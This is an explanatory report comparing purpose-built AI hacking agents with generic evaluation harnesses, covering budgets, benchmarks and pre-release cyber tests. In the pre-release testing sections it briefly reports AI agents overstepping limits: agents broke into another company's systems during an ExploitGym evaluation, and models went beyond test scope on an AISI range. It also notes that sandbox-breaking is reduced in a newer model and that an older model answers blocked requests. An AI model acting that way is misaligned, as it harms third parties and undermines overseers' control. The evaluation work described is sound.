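# Purpose-built offensive security agents compared with generic evaluation harnesses

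## Models, harnesses and what is being compared

Offensive security means attacking software and networks, with their owners' permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Language models can now do a good part of this work unaided, so AI developers and government institutes test new models' hacking ability before release, usually using simple, general-purpose software. Other groups have built far more elaborate systems around the same kinds of model. The company XBOW has one that looks for flaws in websites, Google has one called Big Sleep, and several teams entered theirs in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. When one of these systems does well, it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the software around it.

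### How a model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model keeps no memory from one call to the next. It can write a request to use a tool, but another program, the harness, has to carry out the request. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory and has a rule for stopping. The model and harness together make an agent.

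The core of a harness is a loop. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the one used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's task, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back, so the model can use the result in its next step. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

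An agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times, and the prompt grows each time. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for a single call. Even the simplest loop involves choices about how to handle a long history. Codex, for example, replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. A long task can fail if the harness drops something the agent needs later, such as a password it found in the first hour.

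Many papers say "scaffold" where others say "harness", and Hugging Face notes that usage has not settled. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent's harness from the "evaluation harness", the infrastructure that hands out tasks, records each attempt and grades the outcome. The guide also says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together, which a headline about "the model's score" can obscure.

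### What a purpose-built system adds

A generic harness has no parts made for security work. It is typically one model in a loop with a command line, or an ordinary coding agent such as Codex. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, point out that much of website testing is programming, such as sending requests from a script, trying variations in a loop and searching the replies for a pattern. Coding agents already do all of this, which makes a generic harness a stronger baseline than it sounds.

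A purpose-built system is a harness designed for security work. It adds domain-specific tools, orchestration and verification, in proportions that vary considerably between systems.

PentestGPT V2, one of the research systems that Dhakal and colleagues use for comparison, gives its model 38 tools, each with a fixed input and output format. A general agent could write many such tools, but ready-made ones should save tokens and prevent some mistakes.

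Orchestration is the division of work among several agents or stages and the rules that direct them. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) introduced ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor hands jobs to sub-agents and a separate module writes each sub-agent's instructions for its job. ARTEMIS also splits a long run into sessions by summarising progress, clearing the context window and resuming from the summary. The aim is to keep the agent working on a large target for many hours without losing track of the overall task.

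Verification means checking that a reported vulnerability is real, usually by reproducing its effect. A validator is the program or separate agent that does this. ARTEMIS has a triage module that tests whether each finding is relevant and reproducible, and MAPTA, another research system, requires a working demonstration for every finding. A validator removes false positives (reports of vulnerabilities that are not real) but does not find new vulnerabilities. Removing false positives affects how much an agent gains from repeated attempts.

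The boundary between purpose-built and generic harnesses moves over time. ARTEMIS's task list and note-taking come from coding agents, and Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding agent, can already run several agents at once. Some orchestration that counted as specialised a few years ago now comes with generic harnesses, so a comparison depends partly on how recent the generic baseline is.

### Puzzles, ranges, bounties and fuzzers

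Security researchers test agents in a few standard settings. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the agent receives a description and some starter files and must recover a hidden string, the flag. *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards institute NIST, describes a cyber range as a simulated version of an organisation's network, systems and applications. Testers use cyber ranges to see whether an agent can complete an attack with many steps.

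A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for valid reports of vulnerabilities in real systems. CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, presents such programmes as a way to find flaws before attackers exploit them.

Fuzzers are older than any of these agents and need no language model. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and monitors it for failures. According to the fuzzing handbook of the software foundation CNCF, the most common type keeps the inputs that reached new parts of the code and uses them to generate more. An engineer has to write a small entry point, the fuzz target, that passes each input to the software under test. The handbook's name for this entry point is also "harness", which has a different meaning there than in "evaluation harness".

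### The harness effect

The quantity of interest is a difference:

**harness effect = success(model, purpose-built) − success(model, generic)**

Both terms use the same model, tasks and budget, which is the limit on the system's tokens, actions, time or money. The result is in percentage points and can be negative.

The model has to stay fixed when harnesses are compared because a harness's effect may differ from one model to the next. In software engineering, *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that the gains from complex harnesses over a minimal one generally shrank as models improved. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) suggests that this trend may not always hold. It tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants. The choice of harness changed accuracy by as much as 28 points within a single model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was the top tier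 of the three Claude models tested. Neither study concerns hacking, but together they suggest that a harness effect measured on one model may not carry over to its successor.

Budget matters at least as much. When *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared harnesses on programming tasks, the pass rate moved by 0 to 8 points, while the tokens used per solved task differed about 40-fold. A comparison without a common budget may therefore mostly measure which harness used more tokens. A single common budget is not quite enough either. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats capability as a curve that rises with the compute an agent may use. No model the institute tested could finish one of its cyber ranges, "The Last Ones", with a budget below 30 million tokens. Two harnesses compared on completing that range at 10 million tokens would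 both have scored zero, even if one performed better than the other at 50 million.

Comparing a company's live results with a developer's test score breaks all of these conditions at once. Suppose a firm announces that its system found 50 vulnerabilities in customers' software, and a developer reports that its model solved 60% of a set of puzzles (both figures are invented). The difference between these numbers would not be meaningful. The first is a count that leaves out missed flaws and failed attempts, while the second is a share of a fixed list. The firm may also use a different model, or several. It chooses its targets and can spend as much as a find is worth to it, and its staff may review reports before sending them out.

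Research papers have a milder form of the same problem. Dhakal and colleagues observe that each group typically reports its own architecture with a different model, and that prompts, tools, budgets and sometimes the selection of tasks differ too. Their remedy is an "architecture residual", the published score of a purpose-built system minus the score of an ordinary coding agent running the closest available model. This approximates the harness effect but doesn't isolate it, because they used the published scores as reported and the budgets were unequal.

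Elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability, can also make a very large difference to scores. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a CTF collection on which early published scores reached 40% and another team later reached 92% after five weeks of work. Such jumps are good reason to suspect that quick tests in simple harnesses understate what models can do. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the harness alone, because different teams did the work at different times.

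### The same budget spent two ways

An example with invented numbers shows how much the budget condition can matter. A generic harness solves a task in 20% of attempts, at a cost of one unit per attempt. A purpose-built system with the same model solves it in 30% of attempts, at a cost of three units per attempt. The purpose-built system leads by 10 percentage points when each gets one attempt.

However, the generic harness can make three attempts for the price of one purpose-built attempt. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. At equal budget, the harness effect is therefore 30 − 48.8 = −18.8 points. To match the generic harness, the purpose-built system would have to cost at most about 1.6 times as much per attempt, or succeed nearly half the time.

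If each attempt has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which evaluators call pass@k. Another measure of the same trade-off is cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* credits this measure to Irregular, a firm that also tests models on cyber tasks. Here the cost per success is five units for the generic harness and ten for the purpose-built one.

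All of this rests on two assumptions, and both are shaky in practice.

Repeated attempts may not be independent, since a model that fails because it never considers the right kind of flaw will probably fail the same way next time. *UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough correction, in which k attempts count as about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ρ = 0.5, three attempts with the generic harness count as 1.5. Their combined chance of success drops from 48.8%, which assumes independence, to 28.4%, slightly below the purpose-built system's 30%.

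A correlation of that size is realistic. Dhakal and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5 twice over 104 web-hacking puzzles published by XBOW. Each pass solved 70 puzzles, or 67.3%. The simple formula, which assumes equally hard puzzles and independent passes, predicts that about 89% would be solved at least once. The two passes together solved only 81, or 77.9%, because 59 puzzles were solved both times. That overlap gives a correlation of about 0.5 across the set. Part of the correlation reflects uneven difficulty, since easy puzzles are solved in both passes and the hardest in neither, even when repeated runs at any one puzzle are independent.

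Independence also requires a target that returns to its starting state. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) distinguish targets that an attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on the attacker's own machine, from targets that retain the effects of earlier actions, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures. They allow only one attempt on the second kind. Under that limit, the purpose-built system in the invented example again leads, by 30% to 20%.

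Repeated attempts help only if something can recognise the successful one. In a CTF, the flag does this. Wei and colleagues treat cybersecurity tasks in general as having perfect verifiers, on the grounds that unauthorised access or a recovered secret is easy to see. That seems right for flags but too generous for a report that source code contains a vulnerability, because a false alarm can read much like a real finding. Without a way to check, a person who picks one of the three generic attempts at random has the same 20% chance of success as with a single attempt.

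Most real validators fall in between, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) works out this case mathematically. Suppose the generic harness submits the first attempt its validator accepts, and the validator accepts every true success. If the validator also accepts one failure in ten, the chance of a correct submission within three attempts is 44.8%. If it accepts half of the failures, the chance is 31.2%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 33.3%, because two out of every three accepted attempts are failures.

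Purpose-built systems add a validator, among other parts. CTF scoring gives the generic harness a validator that it would lack on real software, so a comparison on CTFs may understate what verification contributes elsewhere.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show in principle | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tests | What a model achieves in one particular harness, usually a generic one | How the same model would do in a purpose-built system |
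| Benchmark experiments with a fixed model | The harness effect itself, if budgets match | Whether it holds on real targets, which are larger and have no flags |
| A trial on a live network | Whether harnesses with the same model differ on a large, real target | How much is chance, since such trials allow few runs |
| A competition | What complete systems achieve on common tasks under common rules | Whether the model, the tools or the team's strategy made the difference |
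| Bug-bounty and production records | That a system finds flaws which the software's owners accept as real | How many attempts failed, what they cost and how much people helped |
| Searches of real source code | Whether simple and elaborate harnesses find the same vulnerabilities | How many vulnerabilities both missed |

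## How models are tested for hacking ability before release

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a system card, a developer's report on how it tested a new model. According to the card, GPT-5 did no better on CTFs than o3, an older OpenAI model, and could not solve any of the company's cyber ranges unaided. OpenAI said such results were likely lower bounds on what the model could do. XBOW disputed the card's modest assessment of GPT-5's hacking ability, citing results from its own system.

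The lower-bound caveat matters most when a model falls short of a danger threshold in a simple harness, because that result is reliable only if nobody builds a much better one. A model that passes the threshold would still pass with a better harness. OpenAI treated no model as "High" in cybersecurity until February 2026, so GPT-5 fell short. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra at the next level up, "Critical". By OpenAI's definition, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

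### What the agents are given

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that have changed almost completely since GPT-5. OpenAI retired its internal CTFs because recent models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. Most of the replacements use real software. AISI still uses CTFs, along with cyber ranges. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI runs both.

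| Test | What the agent gets | Limits and attempts | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (OpenAI) | Source code of a browser's JavaScript engine, a known flaw, its fix, debugging tools | Five attempts per flaw | Share of 16 stages reached on the way to full control |
| ExploitGym (OpenAI) | Source code, a description of a known flaw, an input that triggers it; no internet | A token cap, no time limit | A flag taken from the target, plus a judge agent's confirmation that the intended flaw was used |
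| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Compiled programs without source code | Scores for one attempt and for four | All six objectives met |
| Expert-led tests (OpenAI) | Source code, debuggers, disassemblers, web access, up to 64 subagents | Successes took up to 41 hours | A working attack on real software |
| CTFs (AISI) | 71 self-contained puzzles | 50 million tokens, five attempts | The flag |
| The Last Ones (AISI) | A foothold in a simulated company network, standard security tools | 100 million tokens, five or ten attempts | Steps completed, out of 32 |

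Tests vary a lot in how much help they give the model. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both start from a known flaw, so they measure whether a model can turn a flaw into an attack but provide little evidence of whether it could have found the flaw. SEC-bench Pro, another of OpenAI's tests, also covers discovery, using 183 confirmed vulnerabilities in two browser engines. OpenAI found that the benchmark's public grader could not reliably identify which flaw had caused a crash, so it added a second agent to investigate the cause. This agent validates results for grading, whereas a purpose-built system would put it inside the model's working loop so that the model could act on its verdict.

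Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects some of the answers were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

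A better harness also can't raise a perfect score. Scores on Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, can still improve. The test gives the model source code and 22 challenges, 21 of them based on previously unknown flaws. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

Scoring rules can affect results as much as tools do. On ExploitBench, OpenAI counts every stage reached in any of five attempts at a flaw, so a single attempt that achieves full control earns full marks for that flaw. Anthropic ran its models on the same 41 flaws with three attempts each. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of achieving full control, the chance of at least one success would be 49% with three attempts and 67% with five, even with the same model and harness.

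### Anthropic's tests, and the version that customers get

Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, were released in November 2026. They share one underlying model, and Fable has stricter safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's main hacking result, which comes from CVE Rediscovery, a benchmark of 1,829 vulnerabilities that were already public. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

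That lead looks less general because the two models are roughly level on Anthropic's other evaluations of this ability, according to a footnote reported in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Because the test is built on published flaws, a model may also have read about some of them in training, a problem OpenAI met with ExploitBench.

The other evaluations overlap with OpenAI's. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model from earlier in 2026, lists ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, and CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular also runs for OpenAI. According to the card, Opus 5 had become better at identifying vulnerabilities but remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A single "cyber" score would hide that difference, and a harness could plausibly help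 with one skill but not the other.

Two Anthropic models have also saturated Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. According to *Section 3*, an online rendering of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), both that model and the earlier Opus 4.6 got perfect scores. On CyberGym, which gives a model one attempt to reproduce each of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%.

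Developers usually run these tests on versions with fewer safeguards than the public gets. Anthropic disabled Opus 5.5's safeguards for the CVE Rediscovery comparison. The results in *Path to Astra* reflect a restricted access programme for defenders, and OpenAI notes that the default version is configured differently. Fable 5.2, the version open to everyone, blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, and Help Net Security reports that an older model answers blocked cybersecurity requests. A security company that uses the public version in its own harness may therefore get worse results than the developer did with a plain one, and comparing the two would understate what the company's harness adds.

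### AISI's harness and its two ranges

In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute says it committed early to automated tests partly because it often has only a short time with a model before release. McFadyen and colleagues report that AISI's ranges use a standard agent loop that summarises long histories, as Codex does. The agent can use Kali Linux, an operating system with many built-in security tools, and some additional cyber tools. The harness also notifies the model when it has succeeded.

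This setup is partly purpose-built and partly generic. Its tools are specialised, but its control loop is very basic, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calls it a simple scaffold that understates what models can do.

The top two models score too close together on expert-level CTFs to be ranked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's pass rates as 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had earlier put Mythos Preview at 73%, so the two published figures for that model differ by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 2.8 points between it and GPT-5.5.

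The Last Ones, the first of AISI's two ranges, simulates an attack on a company. According to The Decoder, its network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the agent starts without passwords and must reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower, the second range, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Models did badly on it at first. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, reports that the most recent models tested, up to February 2026, averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

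Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not finish Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network before reaching the industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 then finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished the Cooling Tower range before.

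With only ten attempts each, two equally capable Mythos checkpoints would still show a gap at least as wide as 3 against 6 on The Last Ones about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, given nine successes in total). The improvement is probably real, because the newer checkpoint also finished a range that the older one could not. But The Last Ones alone would not establish it, nor would it establish that a harness helped if completions rose from three to six. The count for GPT-5.5 also changed when AISI later gave it as 3 of 10. The Decoder labels the OpenAI model in the accompanying chart GPT-5.5-Cyber, so the two counts may refer to different versions.

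The ranges are also easier than a real company network in some respects. AISI points out that they have no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. This probably favours simple harnesses that try many things over systems designed to be careful.

### How a larger budget can look like a better harness

For about 8% of AISI's narrow tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On the ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* stresses that the person running the model needs no particular technical skill to raise the budget.

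Even those budgets may be too small. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on the CTFs were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off: Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the range.

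Comparing a purpose-built agent with a generic harness can mislead when the two have different token limits, as GPT-5.5's results show. AISI has six narrow tasks that it expects to take a human expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time but was less reliable on the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time too. If a security company had run GPT-5.5 in its own system with 50 million tokens and compared the result with AISI's capped score, it would have seen an improvement on the sixth task. It might well have credited its own tools, even though AISI's simple harness produces the same improvement when given more tokens.

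AISI finds that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. By this rough calculation, a system that used four times as many tokens as the test it was compared with would gain about 11 points even if its harness were no better. Purpose-built systems can easily use four times as many, because every extra agent uses tokens and a validator that repeats an attack uses more.

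A run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing gets expensive because testers run many tasks several times each, but a company looking for a valuable flaw in one product can afford to use well over 50 million tokens.

The effects of token budget and harness can't be separated completely, though. Long runs depend on the summaries that AISI's harness makes once the running context passes 130,000 tokens, so some of the gain from a larger budget comes from the summarising. AISI also counts both the tokens a model reads and those it writes towards the budget, so a harness that keeps its prompts short can take more steps.

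AISI says it cannot determine precisely how much of the gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model, but it finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones in the same type of harness. Its "time horizon" measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, AISI estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Progress also appears faster at the higher limit, where the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper.

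The benefit of extra tokens depends on whether the agent spends them on one long attempt or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on non-cyber benchmarks and found that splitting the budget helped least where the agent works in an environment that keeps its state, such as a command line. Hacking mostly happens in such environments. If the result carries over, the repeated short attempts that work well on short puzzles would be a poor substitute for one sustained attempt on a network.

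### Epoch AI's combined index

There are many tests, each run in its own way. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single scale by adapting its general index of AI capabilities. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend that had held since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

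The index mostly measures how well models build exploits. Very few of its benchmarks cleanly measure whether a model can find a flaw, and an attacker needs both skills. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from a handful of tests, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's ranges, while older ones such as Cybench had little room left to show a difference.

An aggregate like this also depends on the harness and budget behind each score. AISI lets an agent use up to 100 million tokens on a range, and CyberGym allows one attempt per flaw. Averaging over benchmarks evens out some of these differences, but if most testers moved to larger budgets between one model and the next, the newer model would look further ahead than it is. The index is reasonable evidence that model ability jumped in early 2026, but it doesn't measure how much a purpose-built system would have added.

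### Whether pre-release tests are still generic

Testers now do far more to elicit a model's hacking ability than run it in a bare loop with a small budget. The strongest example is a pair of expert-led tests in which OpenAI had Astra work on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. Astra ran in the standard Codex harness, with up to 64 subagents and the highest reasoning setting. Specialists supervised for safety and checked results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

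Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The specialists then noticed that the test build lacked some of the protections in the public release and asked the model to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra gained higher privileges within 12 hours. An ordinary coding agent, with no harness designed for security work, was therefore enough for some of the hardest targets. However, it went on to attack the official browser release because the specialists noticed the missing protections and told it to continue. In a purpose-built system, a validator might have done this.

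The subagents also narrow the gap between Codex and purpose-built systems such as ARTEMIS. A company that compared its orchestration with a single-agent loop would be using a baseline that OpenAI no longer uses for its most demanding tests.

Outside firms also test models for hacking ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on three sets of tests, of which FrontierCyber is the closest to real work. It gives a model a security goal on current software or hardware, with no planted flaw and no set route. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges but none in the top "Elite" class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular describes the tasks and the scoring but mentions no specialised attack system around the model. The firm contributed harder targets, and involving a security company does not in itself mean using a purpose-built harness. For Mythos 5.2,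 Help Net Security names AISI, METR and Frontier Design as outside testers, but in connection with unsafe behaviour, not hacking scores.

Safety concerns, however, lead evaluators to restrict what agents can do during tests. During an earlier evaluation, agents working on ExploitGym broke into another company's systems. OpenAI tested Astra on a version of the benchmark that stays offline and does not let the agent install software. OpenAI says that models from two developers also sometimes went beyond the scope of the test during an AISI range evaluation in July 2026. Tighter isolation is sensible, but it takes away tools and information that a company testing its customers' systems could let its agents use. The Astra card repeats OpenAI's caveat that its results are a lower bound on capability, which explicitly mentions different scaffolding. Tighter isolation gives that caveat more practical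 meaning than it had in 2025.

In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, or 15%, while the newer Astra solved 38%. A harness would have to raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 23 percentage points to match Astra's.

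## Benchmark experiments that keep the model fixed

Few experiments have shown a harness raising a model's score by as much as 23 points, and most of those compared it with a weak baseline. The gain depends heavily on which generic harness is used as the baseline.

### Ordinary coding agents on 104 web puzzles

Dhakal and colleagues gave OpenCode and Pi, two other general coding agents, the same XBOW puzzles as Codex. All three used GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, could spend at most $0.75 per puzzle and attempted all 104 twice. The researchers planted a new random flag before each run, so an agent could not succeed by remembering a published one. The agents had the security tools that come with Kali Linux but no security-specific planner, memory or validator.

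Codex solved 70 puzzles in each pass, while OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46. MAPTA, a purpose-built agent, solved 80 with GPT-5, according to its developers. Averaged over the two passes, MAPTA's lead is 9.6 percentage points over Codex, about 24 over OpenCode and about 27 over Pi. A paper that used Pi as its generic baseline could therefore have reported nearly three times the benefit for MAPTA as one that used Codex.

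Codex's lead over the other coding agents comes partly from spending more. One Codex pass solved 70 puzzles for $27.71, while two OpenCode passes together solved 67 for $23.86.

Higher spending doesn't explain MAPTA's lead, since its run over the whole set cost $21.38, less than a single Codex pass. Codex needed two passes, costing $55.42 in total, to solve 81 puzzles.

Chance is also unlikely to explain all of the ten-puzzle lead. Between the two Codex passes, 22 puzzles switched between solved and unsolved, which implies that the total for one pass has a standard deviation of about 3.3 puzzles. If MAPTA varies as much, the difference between one MAPTA pass and the average of two Codex passes would have a standard deviation of about 4 puzzles, and the lead is 2.5 times that.

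Differences in set-up could still account for some of the lead. Dhakal and colleagues had to repair about 40 of the puzzles before using them, so the two systems faced slightly different versions. Even so, this result is the best evidence in the comparison that a purpose-built harness can beat a good generic one.

PentestGPT V2's lead is smaller and less certain. Codex averaged 79.8% with GPT-5.2. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that their own system, PentestGPT V2, scored 85% with the same model when extended reasoning was on, about 5 points ahead of Codex, and 76% when it was off, about 4 points behind.

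Dhakal and colleagues also tried the simplest kind of specialisation, putting security advice in the prompt, but it didn't help. Codex solved 64 and then 58 puzzles with detailed task instructions, and 60 and then 68 with a security-specific system prompt, compared with 70 both times by default. Both versions also cost more than the default.

Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 in Codex helped far more, raising the score by 25 points to 92.3%, or 96 puzzles solved in each pass. The limit for these runs was $5 per puzzle, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 puzzles for no more than $0.75 each. Codex with GPT-5.5 misses only eight puzzles per pass, so a purpose-built system can improve on it by less than 8 points on this benchmark.

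### Which specialised parts helped

Dhakal and colleagues suggest that structured memory, control over the search, a separate validator and browser automation might explain why the purpose-built systems did better, but they did not run an ablation, which would add or remove these parts one at a time.

Deng and colleagues ran an ablation of PentestGPT V2 with GPT-5.2. Without its specialised parts, the system solved 54% of the XBOW puzzles. Adding its tools and reference material raised this to 68%, and then adding a planner raised it to 77%. The complete system, which also keeps a memory store outside the context window, solved 85%.

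Those gains total 31 points, but Codex scored 79.8% with the same model and none of these parts. About 26 of the 31 points therefore only raised the system to the level of an ordinary coding agent. An ablation can make a part look valuable because the stripped-down system lacks features that any good generic harness already has.

The older purpose-built systems that Deng and colleagues tested on the same puzzles have a similar problem:

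| Harness | Kind | With GPT-5 | With GPT-5.2 | Score reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | General | 67.3% | 79.8% | Dhakal and colleagues |
| OpenCode | General | 53.4% | – | Dhakal and colleagues |
| Pi | General | 50.0% | – | Dhakal and colleagues |
| MAPTA | Purpose-built | 76.9% | – | Its developers |
| PentestGPT V2 | Purpose-built | – | 85% | Deng and colleagues |
| PentestAgent | Purpose-built | 49% | 61% | Deng and colleagues |
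| VulnBot | Purpose-built | 45% | 56% | Deng and colleagues |
| Cochise | Purpose-built | 43% | – | Deng and colleagues |
| PentestGPT (original) | Purpose-built | 42% | 53% | Deng and colleagues |
| AutoPT | Purpose-built | 40% | 50% | Deng and colleagues |

With GPT-5, all five older systems scored below every coding agent's average pass, even though the older systems' scores are the best of three trials. The two groups of researchers used different set-ups, so a gap of a few points means little, but that difference is less likely to explain Codex's 18-point lead over PentestAgent.

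Deng and colleagues conclude that the differences between older systems shrink as models improve, because many parts of those systems compensate for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. The explanation is plausible, but the XBOW scores support it only weakly. The gap between the best and worst system was 12 points with GPT-4o, 9 with GPT-5 and 11 among the four systems retested with GPT-5.2. It shrank mainly relative to the scores, which all rose. *Cochise* (2026), a later paper on a reference harness, reports the same trend from experience, with simpler harnesses and stronger models gradually replacing complex early harnesses in that line of research.

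#### Longer attacks

The ablation gave different results on GOAD, a simulated company network of five Windows machines where an attack takes five to ten linked steps. The tools alone added nothing, and the planner added one machine. The complete system compromised four of the five machines, while the older systems compromised at most two. These counts are small, but they are consistent with the failures Deng and colleagues found when they examined 200 failed runs. Better tools would fix 68% of failures on XBOW puzzles, which usually take one to three steps, but 79% of failures on GOAD persisted regardless of the tools. In these GOAD runs, agents forgot passwords they had found, stayed too long on one approach, or kept gathering information without acting on it.

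The planner tries to prevent this by scoring the difficulty of each possible path:

**difficulty = 0.3 × H + 0.3 × (1 − E) + 0.2 × C + 0.2 × (1 − S)**

All four inputs range from 0 to 1. H is the estimated number of steps left, relative to other paths. E is the strength of the evidence, C is the share of the context window in use, and S is the success rate on this path so far. The agent gathers more information when the path's score is above 0.6 and attacks when it is below 0.3. Between those thresholds, the model decides. The planner drops a path that still scores above 0.8 after three attempts.

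Suppose a path has H = 0.8, E = 0.3, C = 0.5 and S = 0.25 (invented values). Its difficulty is 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.70, so the agent keeps investigating. If it then confirms a flaw, E might rise to 0.8 and H fall to 0.4. The difficulty drops to 0.43, and the model chooses what to do. The exact weights seem to matter little, since completion stayed within 3% when the researchers varied them.

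*APT-Agent* (2026) reports another ablation with large gains. The full system succeeded in 59 of 70 runs, or 84%. The success rate was 71% without a module that corrects faulty calls to attack tools, 66% without a component that prevents redundant actions, and 54% without both. The two parts seem to solve separate problems, because removing both lowered the success rate by 30 points, close to the sum of the separate losses. Of the system's 53 calls to one toolkit, 16 named modules that did not exist, and the correction module fixed ten of them. As with PentestGPT V2, though, the baseline is a stripped-down version of the same system, so the 30 points may overstate the advantage over a good coding agent.

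### Three agents against one

David and Gervais (2026) tested orchestration separately from tools in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*. They had built MAPTA, and they used similar prompts to compare five ways of organising agents. The targets were 10 small websites and 10 small compiled programs, all deliberately vulnerable. Each arrangement ran with three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2), with and without access to the source code, for 600 runs in total. Prompts, tools and limits per run stayed the same.

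| Arrangement | Flaw found and confirmed | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Three agents working separately | 64.2% | $0.143 |
| Three agents that vote on the likeliest flaw | 45.8% | $0.212 |
| A central planner with specialists | 36.7% | $0.115 |
| A planner plus a second branch | 51.7% | $0.155 |

The three separate agents did best, but they did not coordinate. Each examined the target and tested its own list of suspected flaws, and the system kept the best result. This is essentially three attempts with a validator, and a run cost about three times as much as with one agent. If the attempts had been independent, about 88% of runs would have succeeded. The actual success rate implies a correlation of about 0.5 between attempts, close to the value for two Codex passes on the XBOW puzzles.

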